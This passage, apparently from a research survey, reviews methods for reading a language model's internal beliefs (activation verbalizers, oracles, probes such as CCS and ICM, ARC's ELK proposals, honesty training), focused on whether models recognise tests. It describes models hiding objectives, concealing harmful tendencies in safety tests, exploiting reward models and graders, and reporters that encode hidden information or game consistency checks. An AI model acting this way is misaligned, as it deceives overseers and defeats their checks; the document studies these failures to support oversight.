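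Most of the audits still failed. The translations helped the auditor see what connected the model's odd habits, but not find significantly more of them. When the auditor could search only the text from the first stage of training, a search for "reward model" led to the invented paper almost at once, and the autoencoder did not help. The researchers also found that the earlier grading rules gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model, and they added a clause to correct this, which favoured the method. The change is reasonable, since they wanted to know whether internal evidence could replace training data, but it makes comparison with the earlier audits difficult.

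The result also depended on which layer the autoencoder read. The winning one read activations from just before the middle of the network, where other researchers had already located a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the network produced text that mentioned individual biases, but not reward models. An auditor who doesn't know the secret would have no earlier finding like this to help choose a layer. The measurements of test recognition in Opus 4.6 all came from one layer, two-thirds of the way through, so they could have missed anything that the model represents only in other layers.

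### Which claims in a translation to believe

Translations contain invented details. One translation, for a prompt that asked for a rhyming couplet, quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for patterns in these errors by having a model check each claim against the original text. Claims were true more often when they described the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred in the translations of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Reconstruction improved throughout training, while the rate of false claims stayed about the same.

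All of this concerns claims about the text, which anyone can check. The researchers assume that the same patterns hold for claims about what the model was thinking. They advise reading for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Translations of its activations in one such conversation contained references to Russian well before the reply and before any plausible clue in the message. This led the researchers to guess that the training data contained prompts translated into English alongside replies left in the original language, and they later found such data. It is hard to think of a question an auditor could have asked in advance that would have led to the same discovery.

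The method requires a lot of compute, which limits how widely it can be used. Reinforcement learning for an open model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each translation is about 500 tokens long, so translating every token becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. For those, an auditor has to translate a sample of the tokens and may miss a brief moment of recognition.

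### Activation oracles and the Jacobian Lens

An activation oracle also turns activations into text, but it answers questions about them instead of writing a general description. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples whose answers they could take from the original text. The oracle had to answer a question about an instruction in the system prompt, answer a yes-or-no question such as whether a review was positive, or give the words just before or after the activation.

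They tested the oracles on the secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues, using prompts in which they demanded the secret. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method, and recovered the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Having the secret-keeping model write as the user still worked far better for the encoded instruction.

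An auditor can ask an oracle directly whether the model thinks it is in a test, but the question suggests an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed scores by up to 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, made up an explanation about memorable brand names. If a natural language autoencoder mentions a test, that is better evidence, because nothing in its prompt refers to tests.

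The Jacobian Lens does without a second language model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a small change to an activation at one layer would shift the network's final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over many tokens and a thousand prompts, which gives one matrix *J* for each layer. The reading for an activation *h* is then

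lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*))

where *W* is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into scores for words, norm is a rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over prompts removes the effects of any one context. The older logit lens amounts to leaving out *J*, as if every layer used the same coordinates as the last.

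In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed the words "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed these representations, harmful tendencies that the model had otherwise concealed could emerge. Unlike translations alone, this is evidence that the model uses the representations. In the model trained to exploit reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias".

A simple matrix is far less able than a language model to make up a story, but the single words it produces are ambiguous. "Fictional" also appeared when a model was playing a character, so the word alone doesn't identify a test. The basic lens misses concepts that take more than one token to write, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Donnelly and colleagues tried it on their own model, using only layers between 38% and 92% of the way through, the range Gurnee's team had identified.

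### Reading the model, the prompt or the reader's own memory

A verbalizer is itself a language model, so it can know and infer things on its own. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ask whether verbalizers reveal anything that isn't available from the prompt. They examined two older methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a copy of the model without further training, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the copy to answer questions about activations. They used the kind of questions found in earlier work, such as which currency a country uses. For comparison, they gave the same model the original text and the question, without any activations.

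| Model | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The scores are average accuracies over six kinds of question. Neither method beat the text alone, so a good score on these questions does not show that a method has read the model's own knowledge. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations, then had an ordinary model answer from the reconstruction. This two-step method matched or beat LIT on four of the six kinds of question. A model that reads activations (a reader) could therefore recover the prompt from them and work out the answer itself. In a controlled test where the reader had knowledge that the model under study lacked, the reader often answered from its own knowledge.

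A capable verbalizer could mention a test that the model under study had not recognised, because the verbalizer could reconstruct text from the model's activations and work out for itself that the text is a test. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls answering from reconstructed text "text inversion" and names it as a reason that oracles are hard to evaluate.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a partial answer. They note that a description of under 500 tokens can't reproduce the longer contexts in their training data, and that translations sometimes quote the text but mostly do other things. But a verbalizer could recognise a test from a few telling details, without the whole prompt. The researchers acknowledge that their verbalizer could in principle draw inferences beyond what the activation contains. They also say that a language model given the full text would probably do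 well on the tasks they used to track translation quality, so those tasks can't settle the question.

Models with planted secrets provide a better check, because the secret is not in the prompt. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers trained on four ordinary models, unchanged, to versions of those models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The translations contained the word at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbalizers had never learned the secret, so they could not have recalled it, but they might still have guessed it from the hints.

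One way to reduce that risk is to run the same text through both the altered model and the original, then translate the difference between their activations. Subtracting should remove much of what comes from the text itself. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered the secret word this way for most of the models they tried. But the method requires a version of the model without the secret, and no such version exists for test recognition.

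The model that reads the activations need not be a copy of the model under study. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that a separate model with 4 billion parameters translated the activations of larger models better than verbalizers built from those larger models did. An auditor could use a reader that lacks the relevant knowledge, which would make it easier to tell whether the knowledge in a translation came from the model under study or from the reader.

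The objection matters less for the audit of the model that exploits reward models. The verbalizer there started as a copy of that model, so its weights also held what the model had learned from the invented documents. When it wrote about reward-model biases, it may have been recalling them rather than reading them from the activation. But the auditor wanted to know what the model had learned about its training, and for facts stored in the weights, the verbalizer's memory is a fair guide to the model's. The objection matters more when the auditor wants to know whether the model recognised a test in a particular conversation, because the verbalizer could report its own conclusion about that conversation instead of the model's.

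### ARC's version of the reconstruction objective

Researchers proposed an objective close to the autoencoder's in a contest that ARC held soon after its report on eliciting latent knowledge. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a family of entries that reward the reporter when its answers are useful to a second AI. In the most common version, the second AI uses the answers to guess the predictor's activations, so the reporter acts as the verbalizer and the second AI as the reconstructor. The entrants hoped that a direct translator would do well, since its answers encode information in a particularly simple and useful form.

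ARC's first counterexample is a reporter that hides information in its phrasing. The fix is to strip out everything but the meaning, and Anthropic's tests with paraphrases and French translations check for the same problem. In the second, harder counterexample, the reporter hides information in the meaning of its answers. Many facts, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, make no difference to anything people can observe, so a reporter can choose its answers about them freely and use the choices as a code. ARC notes that where tampering is plausible, the answer to whether it is occurring may be one of these free choices. In a chat model, "this is a test" could in principle be part of such a code.

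The tests of wording would miss a code carried by false claims, because a false claim stays false when translated into French. Some of Anthropic's results are compatible with such a code. Deleting false claims that were related to the text hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, so the related claims helped the reconstructor. Rewriting translations to remove contradictions also lowered the reconstruction score substantially, and the loss may have grown late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that such rewriting removes information, so it should lower the score. The results could also arise without a code, because a wrong detail can still convey the right theme, as the name of the wrong Korean chronicle does. Replacing false details with other false details on the same theme would help to distinguish a code from this thematic effect. If the score fell sharply,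 the particular falsehoods would be carrying information beyond their theme.

In the original report, Christiano and colleagues had considered the related idea of favouring reporters that help compress the description of the predictor. A direct translator is specific to one predictor and would produce nonsense with most others. A human simulator needs only the predicted video, so it would work with many. Penalising reporters that work with many predictors should therefore favour the direct translator. The counterexample is a human simulator that memorises what its own predictor looks like and is designed to output nonsense when attached to any other. If the predictor is simple to describe, memorising it adds little complexity to the simulator.

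Another group of contest entries proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it, keeping enough information to answer questions but too little to reveal what a person would believe. ARC replied that the best compression might come from simulating a person and recording only the distinctions that matter to people. ARC was unsure whether this would be computationally feasible.

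Autoencoders trained only on descriptions that Opus 4.5 wrote from the text alone explained 30% to 40% of the variance in activations, roughly half of what the finished autoencoders explained. Reinforcement learning added the rest, but the score doesn't show which parts of a translation produced that gain. Whether the model has recognised a test may account for only a tiny share of an activation's variance. Since 20% to 40% of the variance was still unexplained at the end of training, a verbalizer could omit that recognition, or report it where there was none, and lose almost no reward.

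## Consistency checks and other constraints on the answers

Another way to avoid using belief labels is to find a property that distinguishes honest answers from dishonest ones and use it to select a reporter.

In the version that Christiano and colleagues describe, the developer still trains the reporter on questions with known answers, but adds a penalty:

total loss = error on the questions + *λ* × penalty

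The number *λ* sets the penalty's weight. If the known answers contain no mistakes, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same error, so training should favour whichever has the lower penalty. ARC's report and the contest that followed it, which drew 197 proposals, explored many such penalties. ARC described a way around each one, though some of these workarounds depend on pessimistic assumptions.

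### Penalties on complexity and computation

A direct translator may be simpler than a human simulator, because it only has to locate each human concept in the predictor, while the simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world. A penalty on complexity would then favour the translator. But the translator has to grow with the predictor, and the simulator's size depends only on the person's model, so the simulator is simpler when the predictor is large enough. For example, if the predictor represents a room as atoms or fields, a translator needs a long chain of definitions just to count the people in it.

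A penalty on computation is more promising. A direct translator can reuse the predictor's computation of what is happening, while a human simulator has to repeat a person's reasoning for every question. The penalty fails when the predictor is huge and the training questions are easy, because the direct translator then has to search a great many variables for an answer, while a person's reasoning takes little computation to simulate. Christiano and colleagues left open whether harder questions could give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

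In a chat model, some alternatives to the direct translator need less computation than a full simulation of a person. For example, a reader could use very little computation and answer "test" whenever a conversation is laid out like a benchmark. If all the labelled tests are obvious ones, this reader also has a low error, so a penalty on computation could favour it over a reader that finds the network's own conclusion.

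### Penalties for relying on what people can see

The SmartVault's predictor computes the final footage last. A human simulator needs that footage to predict what a person would conclude from it, but a direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising a reporter for reading variables that the predictor computes late. For example, if a thief hides the theft behind a fake screen that later rips, the direct translator can report the theft immediately, while the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether people will see the rip.

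In the counterexample, a thief first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. At that stage, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether the thief will take it. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it can determine either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. It answers earlier than the direct translator but is wrong whenever the thief takes the diamond.

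Some contest entries tried to limit the information the reporter receives. In one version, a second AI tries to reconstruct the footage from the same activations as the reporter, and the reporter is penalized if the second AI succeeds. The Alignment Research Center replied that predicting a person's belief may sometimes require activations that reveal less of the footage than those needed to find the truth. Restricting the reporter to a small, fixed set of activations doesn't help if the predictor doesn't store each fact in a fixed place. Giving many reporters random subsets of the activations fails if every subset large enough for translation is also large enough for simulation.

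A penalty on late variables would probably backfire in a chat model, because the order is reversed. The transcript, which people can see, is the network's input, and the network can recognise a test only after processing it. The penalty would push a reader toward the earliest layers, which contain the wording and layout but probably no conclusion about whether the conversation is a test.

### Rewards for varied answers

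If the footage is identical in two cases but the diamond is missing in only one, a human simulator gives the same answer about both, while a direct translator gives different answers. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to changes in the predictor's state.

A bad reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed, the number a computer uses to generate seemingly random choices. It works out which situations a person would consider possible given the footage and how likely each one is, then uses arbitrary details of the state to pick one. Its answers vary with the state and always look plausible, but they don't depend on what the predictor has concluded about the diamond.

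Suppose a person would guess that 30% of a set of ordinary-looking requests to a chat model are tests. A bad reader takes a few digits from an activation, turns them into a number between 0 and 1, and answers "test" if the number is below 0.3. Its share of "test" answers is believable, and the answers change with the activations. But the network may have recognised a different 30% of the requests as tests, or none of them.

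The Alignment Research Center also found ways around four less direct constraints:

| Constraint | Why it might favour a direct translator | How a bad reporter could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise reporters whose internal workings help another model predict people | A human simulator contains a model of a person | It scrambles its workings so that no other model can use them |
| Penalise large changes in the answer when the predictor's state changes only slightly | A human simulator's answer flips when a trick becomes just too quick for the camera | The predictor's own state may be abrupt, as when adding "not" reverses a sentence |
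| Alter the predictor's state until one answer changes, then check whether the other answers still make sense | The direct translator's other answers should change as the real world would | It detects the interference and treats it as an instruction about which story to tell |
| Train reporters for a series of ever stronger predictors, and penalise large changes from one reporter to the next | Staying honest should take only small updates | A predictor may develop a new way of predicting, for which simulating a person is the smaller update |

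### Checking answers against one another

A simple human simulator treats each case separately, so its answers about different cases may be inconsistent. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing two nearly identical cases of tampering, only one of which is obvious. If the reporter mentions tampering only in the obvious case, it may be reporting what people can detect.

Their subtler check looks for strange correlations. Suppose the SmartVault has a 1% chance of stopping a thief and a 1% chance of faking the footage. Some plans repeatedly access one place in the computer's memory, which people notice but consider harmless. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt the camera, so it gives these plans a 49% chance of faked footage. It therefore predicts that the diamond will look safe half the time, while people would predict only 2%.

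A human simulator has to explain this surprising result in human terms. It reports a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the diamond is safe, but almost no chance of both, because either one is enough to explain the footage. The direct translator reports 49% and 1% for the same events and treats them as independent. Penalising the unexplained negative correlation would therefore count against the human simulator.

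A bad reporter could work out which correlations people will check and adjust its answers to cancel them. It would need to know in which direction people's expectations are wrong. Running the full predictor many times to find out might take more computation than answering honestly, but a model of intermediate size might reveal the same errors with little computation. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. They consider their argument far from conclusive, though, and think some consistency check might still make honesty take much less computation than cheating.

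If ARC had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, it would train many reporters under different constraints and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. A human simulator is unlikely to report tampering that a person wouldn't. ARC rejects selecting reporters that agree with one another, because human simulators may agree more than direct translators do. For questions about tests, a single dissenting answer is weaker evidence, because the reader may have worked out the answer itself.

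### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned consistency into a practical method. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The first text is *x*⁺ and the second is *x*⁻. A linear probe reads the model's activation for each text and gives a probability *p* that the answer in it is true. For each question, training minimises

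*L* = (*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻)))² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, since exactly one of the answers is true. A probe could satisfy it by always giving 0.5, so the second term requires one of the probabilities to be close to 0.

Suppose the question is "Is this conversation a test?" and the conversation is a subtle test that the network has recognised. These readers are invented:

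| Reader | *p*(*x*⁺) | *p*(*x*⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks what the network registered | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Goes by surface cues | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Always hedges | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The loss rules out the reader that hedges, but it doesn't show which of the other two is right. The reader that relies on surface cues has a slightly lower loss because it is more confident.

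Before training the probe, Burns and colleagues normalise the activations by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and doing the same for "No". Without this step, a probe that only detected the word "Yes" would give 1 and 0 for every pair and have a loss of zero. Normalisation removes whatever all the "Yes" texts share, including the effect of the word itself. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that this removes the most salient difference within the pairs, and that the next most salient difference may not be knowledge.

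After normalisation, a linear probe can no longer confidently answer "real" to every conversation, because the average "Yes" and "No" activations are the same. This rules out a persona simulator that always denies being tested, but not one that admits to obvious tests and denies subtle ones. Normalisation also removes any fact that is the same throughout the set, such as the developer's identity. If the network recognises every conversation in the set as a test, that recognition is part of the average and is subtracted too.

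The loss also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "yes". A probe that swaps 0.97 and 0.03 has the same loss but gives the opposite answer. Burns and colleagues reported whichever interpretation was more accurate, which requires labels, though they describe a way to choose without labels in principle. An auditor could use a few obvious tests to decide.

CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias toward one label. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed at about 83%. The model may have kept its knowledge despite the misleading context, but the prefix may also simply have confused it, since correctly answered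 questions had a similar effect on its answers.

Burns and colleagues did not test models that lie. They note that CCS works only if the model actively evaluates whether the text is true. The model may start evaluating whether it is being tested only when it reads a question about testing. The probe uses activations from after that point, so it has the same problem as asking the model directly.

### Consistent answers about something else

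Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that probes for features other than knowledge can also minimize the CCS loss. For any binary feature *h* of a question, such as whether it contains the letter *q*, a probe that gives *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h* has the lowest possible loss. The first term is zero because the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero because one of them is 0. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such feature, or that training would find such a probe.

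Their experiments show that training does find some of them. They randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to prompts asking whether a film review was positive. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many probes perfectly detected which word the prompt contained. In a more realistic version, each prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the tone of the review. Farquhar and colleagues caution that these probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer.

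A third experiment avoids that ambiguity because Alice never states her opinion on the text being classified. According to the prompt, she always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then matched her wrong answers about companies while remaining accurate on other subjects. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

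The consistency requirement may not explain the success of CCS. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, has no consistency requirement, yet it made similar predictions when applied to the differences within the pairs. Much of the success probably comes from building pairs that differ in little besides truth.

Farquhar and colleagues expect more elaborate consistency checks to have a related problem. Representing what many kinds of people believe helps a language model predict their text, and each person's beliefs may be consistent, so they could pass the checks too. The assistant persona is another character whose beliefs the network could represent.

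Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) found more encouraging results when a character's answers were false. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, they trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". For example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They trained probes on Alice's easiest questions, tested them on Bob's hardest, and measured how much of the gap between Bob's false answers and Alice's correct ones each probe recovered.

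| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe trained with labels | 75% | – |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA on the pairs | 54% | 36% |

The last column matters most to an auditor, because the main attraction of an unsupervised method is that it can use all the data without labels. Using all the data made both methods much worse here, possibly because mixing the two characters gives the probe another consistent feature to find, such as Bob's answers. But CCS and PCA probes trained on Alice's easy questions rarely followed Bob's false answers, whereas supervised probes sometimes did in later layers. In one model, varying the style of the prompts reduced what CCS recovered from 67% to nothing, even when it was trained only on Alice's easy questions, and real conversations vary far more than those prompts did.

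### Unsupervised elicitation since 2025

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels that make sense together. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), gives a set of labels *D* the score

*U*(*D*) = *α* · *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*)

*P* measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, *I* counts logical contradictions, and *α* sets the balance between them. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time, fixes contradictions, and keeps changes that improve the score and occasionally ones that don't. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

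| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The labels in the last row come from individual human annotators, so ICM did better than ordinary human supervision there. The comparison with CCS is less direct, because CCS trains a small probe on the model's activations while ICM fine-tunes the whole model.

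Logical consistency contributed less to Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) than the method's name suggests. Removing it made only a moderate difference on questions about misconceptions, though without it the search almost always gave every example the same label. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the method's success to mutual predictability, which also limits it to concepts that are salient to the model. When the researchers secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing.

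*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why such methods work. It treats ICM, debate between models and repeated training on a model's own labels as searches for behaviour that is jointly likely under the pretrained model. Likely behaviour has a short description under that model, so the search favours simple behaviour. ARC's counterexample to complexity penalties therefore applies here. If what people would say is simpler for the model to describe than what is true, the search should favour what people would say.

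ICM could sort transcripts into tests and real conversations, and using it with a pretrained model would avoid interference from an assistant persona. But the labels would have the same limitation as a chat model's answers about finished transcripts, and the pretrained model would also lack anything that later training had taught the chat model about graders.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies used unusually favourable data. They tested CCS, PCA, repeated prompting with the model's own labels, and probes trained on an easy task with known answers. No method was reliable under any of three harder conditions, all of which are likely to arise when auditors check whether a model recognises tests.

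In the first kind of dataset, another feature is more salient than truth. When the researchers asked whether politicians' statements were accurate, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. In an audit, a benchmark's layout could mislead the methods in the same way. In the second kind, nearly all the training examples have the same answer. The researchers used sets of computer commands that were 99% or 100% safe, and an auditor might similarly have many tests but few real conversations. The third kind includes questions without a definite answer, for which a good method should give middling scores. One such question is whether a customer's old request counts as a test when a company replays it to a new model.

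Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several unsupervised predictors, and adding labels from easy tasks to help exclude irrelevant features. Both helped only partly.

### A persona with a consistent story

Training an assistant also produces the kind of consistent answers that these methods search for. Suppose training has rewarded a model for treating every request as genuine. It says that the conversation is real, the user is a person, the files belong to a company and its actions have consequences. These answers agree with one another whether or not the network has recognised a test. ARC's human simulator has to construct a new account for each piece of footage and might make a mistake, but the assistant persona can give the same account every time.

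Christiano and colleagues suggest looking at why a reporter's answers are consistent. A direct translator's answers agree because they reflect structure in the predictor, while a human simulator's agree because it searches for explanations that fit. A persona's answers could instead agree because training rewarded them. In 2021 ARC considered examining the reasons for consistency its most promising approach, but it had no precise definition of a "reason" and no procedure for finding one.

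Comparing answers across contexts is still useful when the auditor also looks at behaviour. The auditor could remove the clues from a test one at a time, run each version several times, and record the model's behaviour and, in a separate copy, its answer to a question about testing. Suppose the answer changes to "real" once the clue that people would notice is gone, but the model keeps behaving as it does in obvious tests until a less visible clue is also removed. The answers then seem to depend on clues that people would notice, while something else affects the behaviour. The auditor would need to make similar changes to real conversations to check whether the less visible clue affects the task for some ordinary reason.

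Related questions can also reveal inconsistencies in the persona's answers, because training may have covered "Is this a test?" but not "Will a program score this reply?" or "Would deleting this file affect anyone?" If a model says that the conversation is real but that deleting the file would affect nobody, at least one of those answers needs explaining.

A contradiction doesn't prove that the model is hiding something. It may have understood the questions differently, as GPT-5.4 may have done when asked about the motivation and the origin of the same transcripts. One question may contain a hint that the other lacks, and random sampling can change the answer even when the question is identical. An auditor should therefore ask each question many times before comparing the answers.

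The network may also have no settled view, as o3's shifts between "training" and "evaluation" suggested. A direct translator would report that uncertainty, and its answers might differ from one moment to the next. Penalising inconsistency would then count against the direct translator and favour a persona that always gives the same answer.

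## Training the model to report honestly

When an assistant gives misleading answers, auditors can look for ways around them, but its developer can also train it to answer truthfully. Some researchers train the assistant to tell the truth in cases where it would have lied, and hope that it will lie less elsewhere. Others train it to produce a separate output, such as a report after each answer, and reward that output only for honesty. The assistant then has nothing to gain from hiding something in the report, even if it might still gain from hiding it in the answer.

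Reasoning models offer some hope that a separate channel could work. Before exploiting a grader, a model sometimes writes "let's hack" in its reasoning but never mentions this in its answer. This is probably because training puts different pressures on the reasoning and the answer, and the model earns no extra reward for keeping its plan out of the reasoning.

### Learning to admit wrong answers

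Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried to train the assistant to be honest about its answers with only 770 short dialogues. They used each of 385 school-level questions in two dialogues, with the assistant answering correctly in one and wrongly in the other. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on both of the assistant's turns, so it learned to give wrong answers half the time as well as to admit them.

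They then gave the model tasks of 20 to 150 turns, with a hidden objective in the system prompt and an instruction to keep it confidential. In one task, the model books travel for a group and must use only American Airlines, although that airline is far more expensive. In another, it plays a tutor who has to get the student's email address.

After each task, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. GPT-4.1 always denied its hidden objectives before the training and almost always admitted them afterwards, and it claimed to have one when it didn't in at most 1% of cases. The F1 score, which is high only if a model admits most of its hidden objectives and makes few false admissions, rose from 0 to 0.98.

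Li and colleagues measured how much the model would reveal by dividing each objective into three details and repeating a four-question interrogation ten times per transcript. They counted a detail as revealed if it came up in at least half of the repetitions. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the untrained model revealed none. The researchers had to start with a multiple-choice question and move to more open ones, because the model denied more when they started with an open question. In three of the four tasks, the results held up when the prompt supplied an innocent objective for the model to confess to instead.

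The model could do this without knowing anything about its internal state, because its objective was written in the prompt. It reported the objective whether or not it had achieved it. The researchers also had the trained model answer questions about transcripts that ordinary GPT-4.1 had produced. It detected hidden objectives almost as well, although it revealed fewer details and the innocent objectives now misled it. Most of what it needed for a yes-or-no answer was therefore in the transcripts.

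Some of the change may also have come from the model becoming less obedient to its system prompt. When a user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt, GPT-4.1 followed the system prompt 72% of the time before the training and 61% afterwards. A model that follows its system prompt less often is also more likely to reveal a secret despite instructions there to keep it. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but probably wasn't the main cause.

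Their experiment most relevant to eliciting latent knowledge supports that view. They collected very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer, which suggests that the model believed this answer. They trained one model to call that answer false and the correct answer true, and another to do the opposite, so that its replies matched what GPT-4.1 apparently believed. The first model lost most of its honesty about hidden objectives, while the second kept much of it. Disobedience doesn't easily explain this difference, because the two models differed in what they said about the answers, not in whether they had learned to give wrong ones.

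This is the choice between truth labels and belief labels, and here training on truth labels did worse. If the same holds for questions about tests, training a model to say "yes, this is a test" whenever that is correct may not make it more honest. In many of those cases the model won't have recognised the test, so it would be learning to assert something it doesn't believe.

### Borrowed mistakes and the model's own

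Teaching a model to give wrong answers could make it less accurate in general. Li and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on three difficult benchmarks as long as they prompted the model to reason step by step. However, in follow-up work in spring 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li found a large drop on factual questions that GPT-4.1 normally answers correctly. A model trained with the original method got 43% of them wrong.

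They tried to avoid this by training a model to admit mistakes it already makes. They sampled ten answers per question from GPT-4.1 and kept the questions it got right between 40% and 80% of the time. One version learned to admit wrong answers that GPT-4.1 had given, and the other learned to admit wrong answers that it had never given.

| Measure | Trained on wrong answers it never gives | Trained on its own mistakes | Untrained GPT-4.1 |
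|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on factual questions it normally gets right | 48% | 11% | 9% |
| Admissions of wrong answers minus false admissions, when told to conceal mistakes | 48 points | 5 points | about 5 points |
| Admits that its own wrong answer is wrong | 27% | 47% | – |

The version trained on its own mistakes remained factually accurate, but it was no more honest than the untrained model when the prompt told it to conceal a mistake. It also did much worse at revealing hidden objectives. Oddly, it was the more likely of the two to disavow its answers, so a habit of admitting fault can't be all that carries over to new situations.

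Chaurasia and colleagues tested the obvious explanation, that a model believes its own mistakes and so training it to disown them contradicts its beliefs. They compared wrong answers that GPT-4.1 gave about 13% of the time with ones it gave about 65% of the time, and the strength of the belief made almost no difference. This result doesn't fit easily with the experiment on very hard questions, but the comparison was small and used only one evaluation. Both experiments also used a single model, whose activations outsiders can't examine.

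The version of the training that makes the model honest in the widest range of cases currently also makes it unreliable about facts, so Chaurasia and colleagues consider it suitable only for auditing. An auditor could train a copy and leave the released model unchanged. But the copy might recognise a transcript as a test when the original had taken it for real work, and its honest answer would then be wrong about the original.

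### A comparison on dishonest models

Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested honesty training more widely in 2025. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of safety research, they compared techniques on 32 model organisms with different forms of dishonesty. The best technique was fine-tuning a model to respond honestly to prompts that encourage deception, on subjects unrelated to those in the evaluation. This raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding certain prompts raised it to 65%.

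Three of the five evaluation settings used models that had learned to lie during training. Honesty training on other subjects therefore made these models lie less about the subject they had learned to lie about, which is encouraging for an auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding. It is less clear how many of the original answers were lies, because *Did you lie?* found that models trained to lie often can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they say.

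Wang and colleagues also tried to build a separate honest channel, in which the model answers between special tags. In one version, they trained the model to write there in a style unlike the assistant's. In another, they trained the assistant to lie in reply to the same questions that the model answered honestly in the channel, so that the model would learn to treat the two differently. Neither version did better than training the assistant to be more honest and adding the tags only when asking the question. The model told the same lies in the channel as it did as the assistant, although its training there had rewarded only honest answers.

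Honesty training seems to help only where the model would otherwise have lied. When Li and colleagues stopped training GPT-4.1 to produce wrong answers and trained it only to admit to wrong answers already in the conversation, the model revealed no details of its hidden objectives. GPT-4.1 could already tell correctly whether such answers were true 99% of the time, so the training had almost no dishonesty to remove.

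A developer who wants honest reports about tests would therefore need conversations in which the assistant recognised a test but would deny it if asked. Finding these conversations requires labels showing what the assistant believed, which the developer doesn't have.

### Confessions

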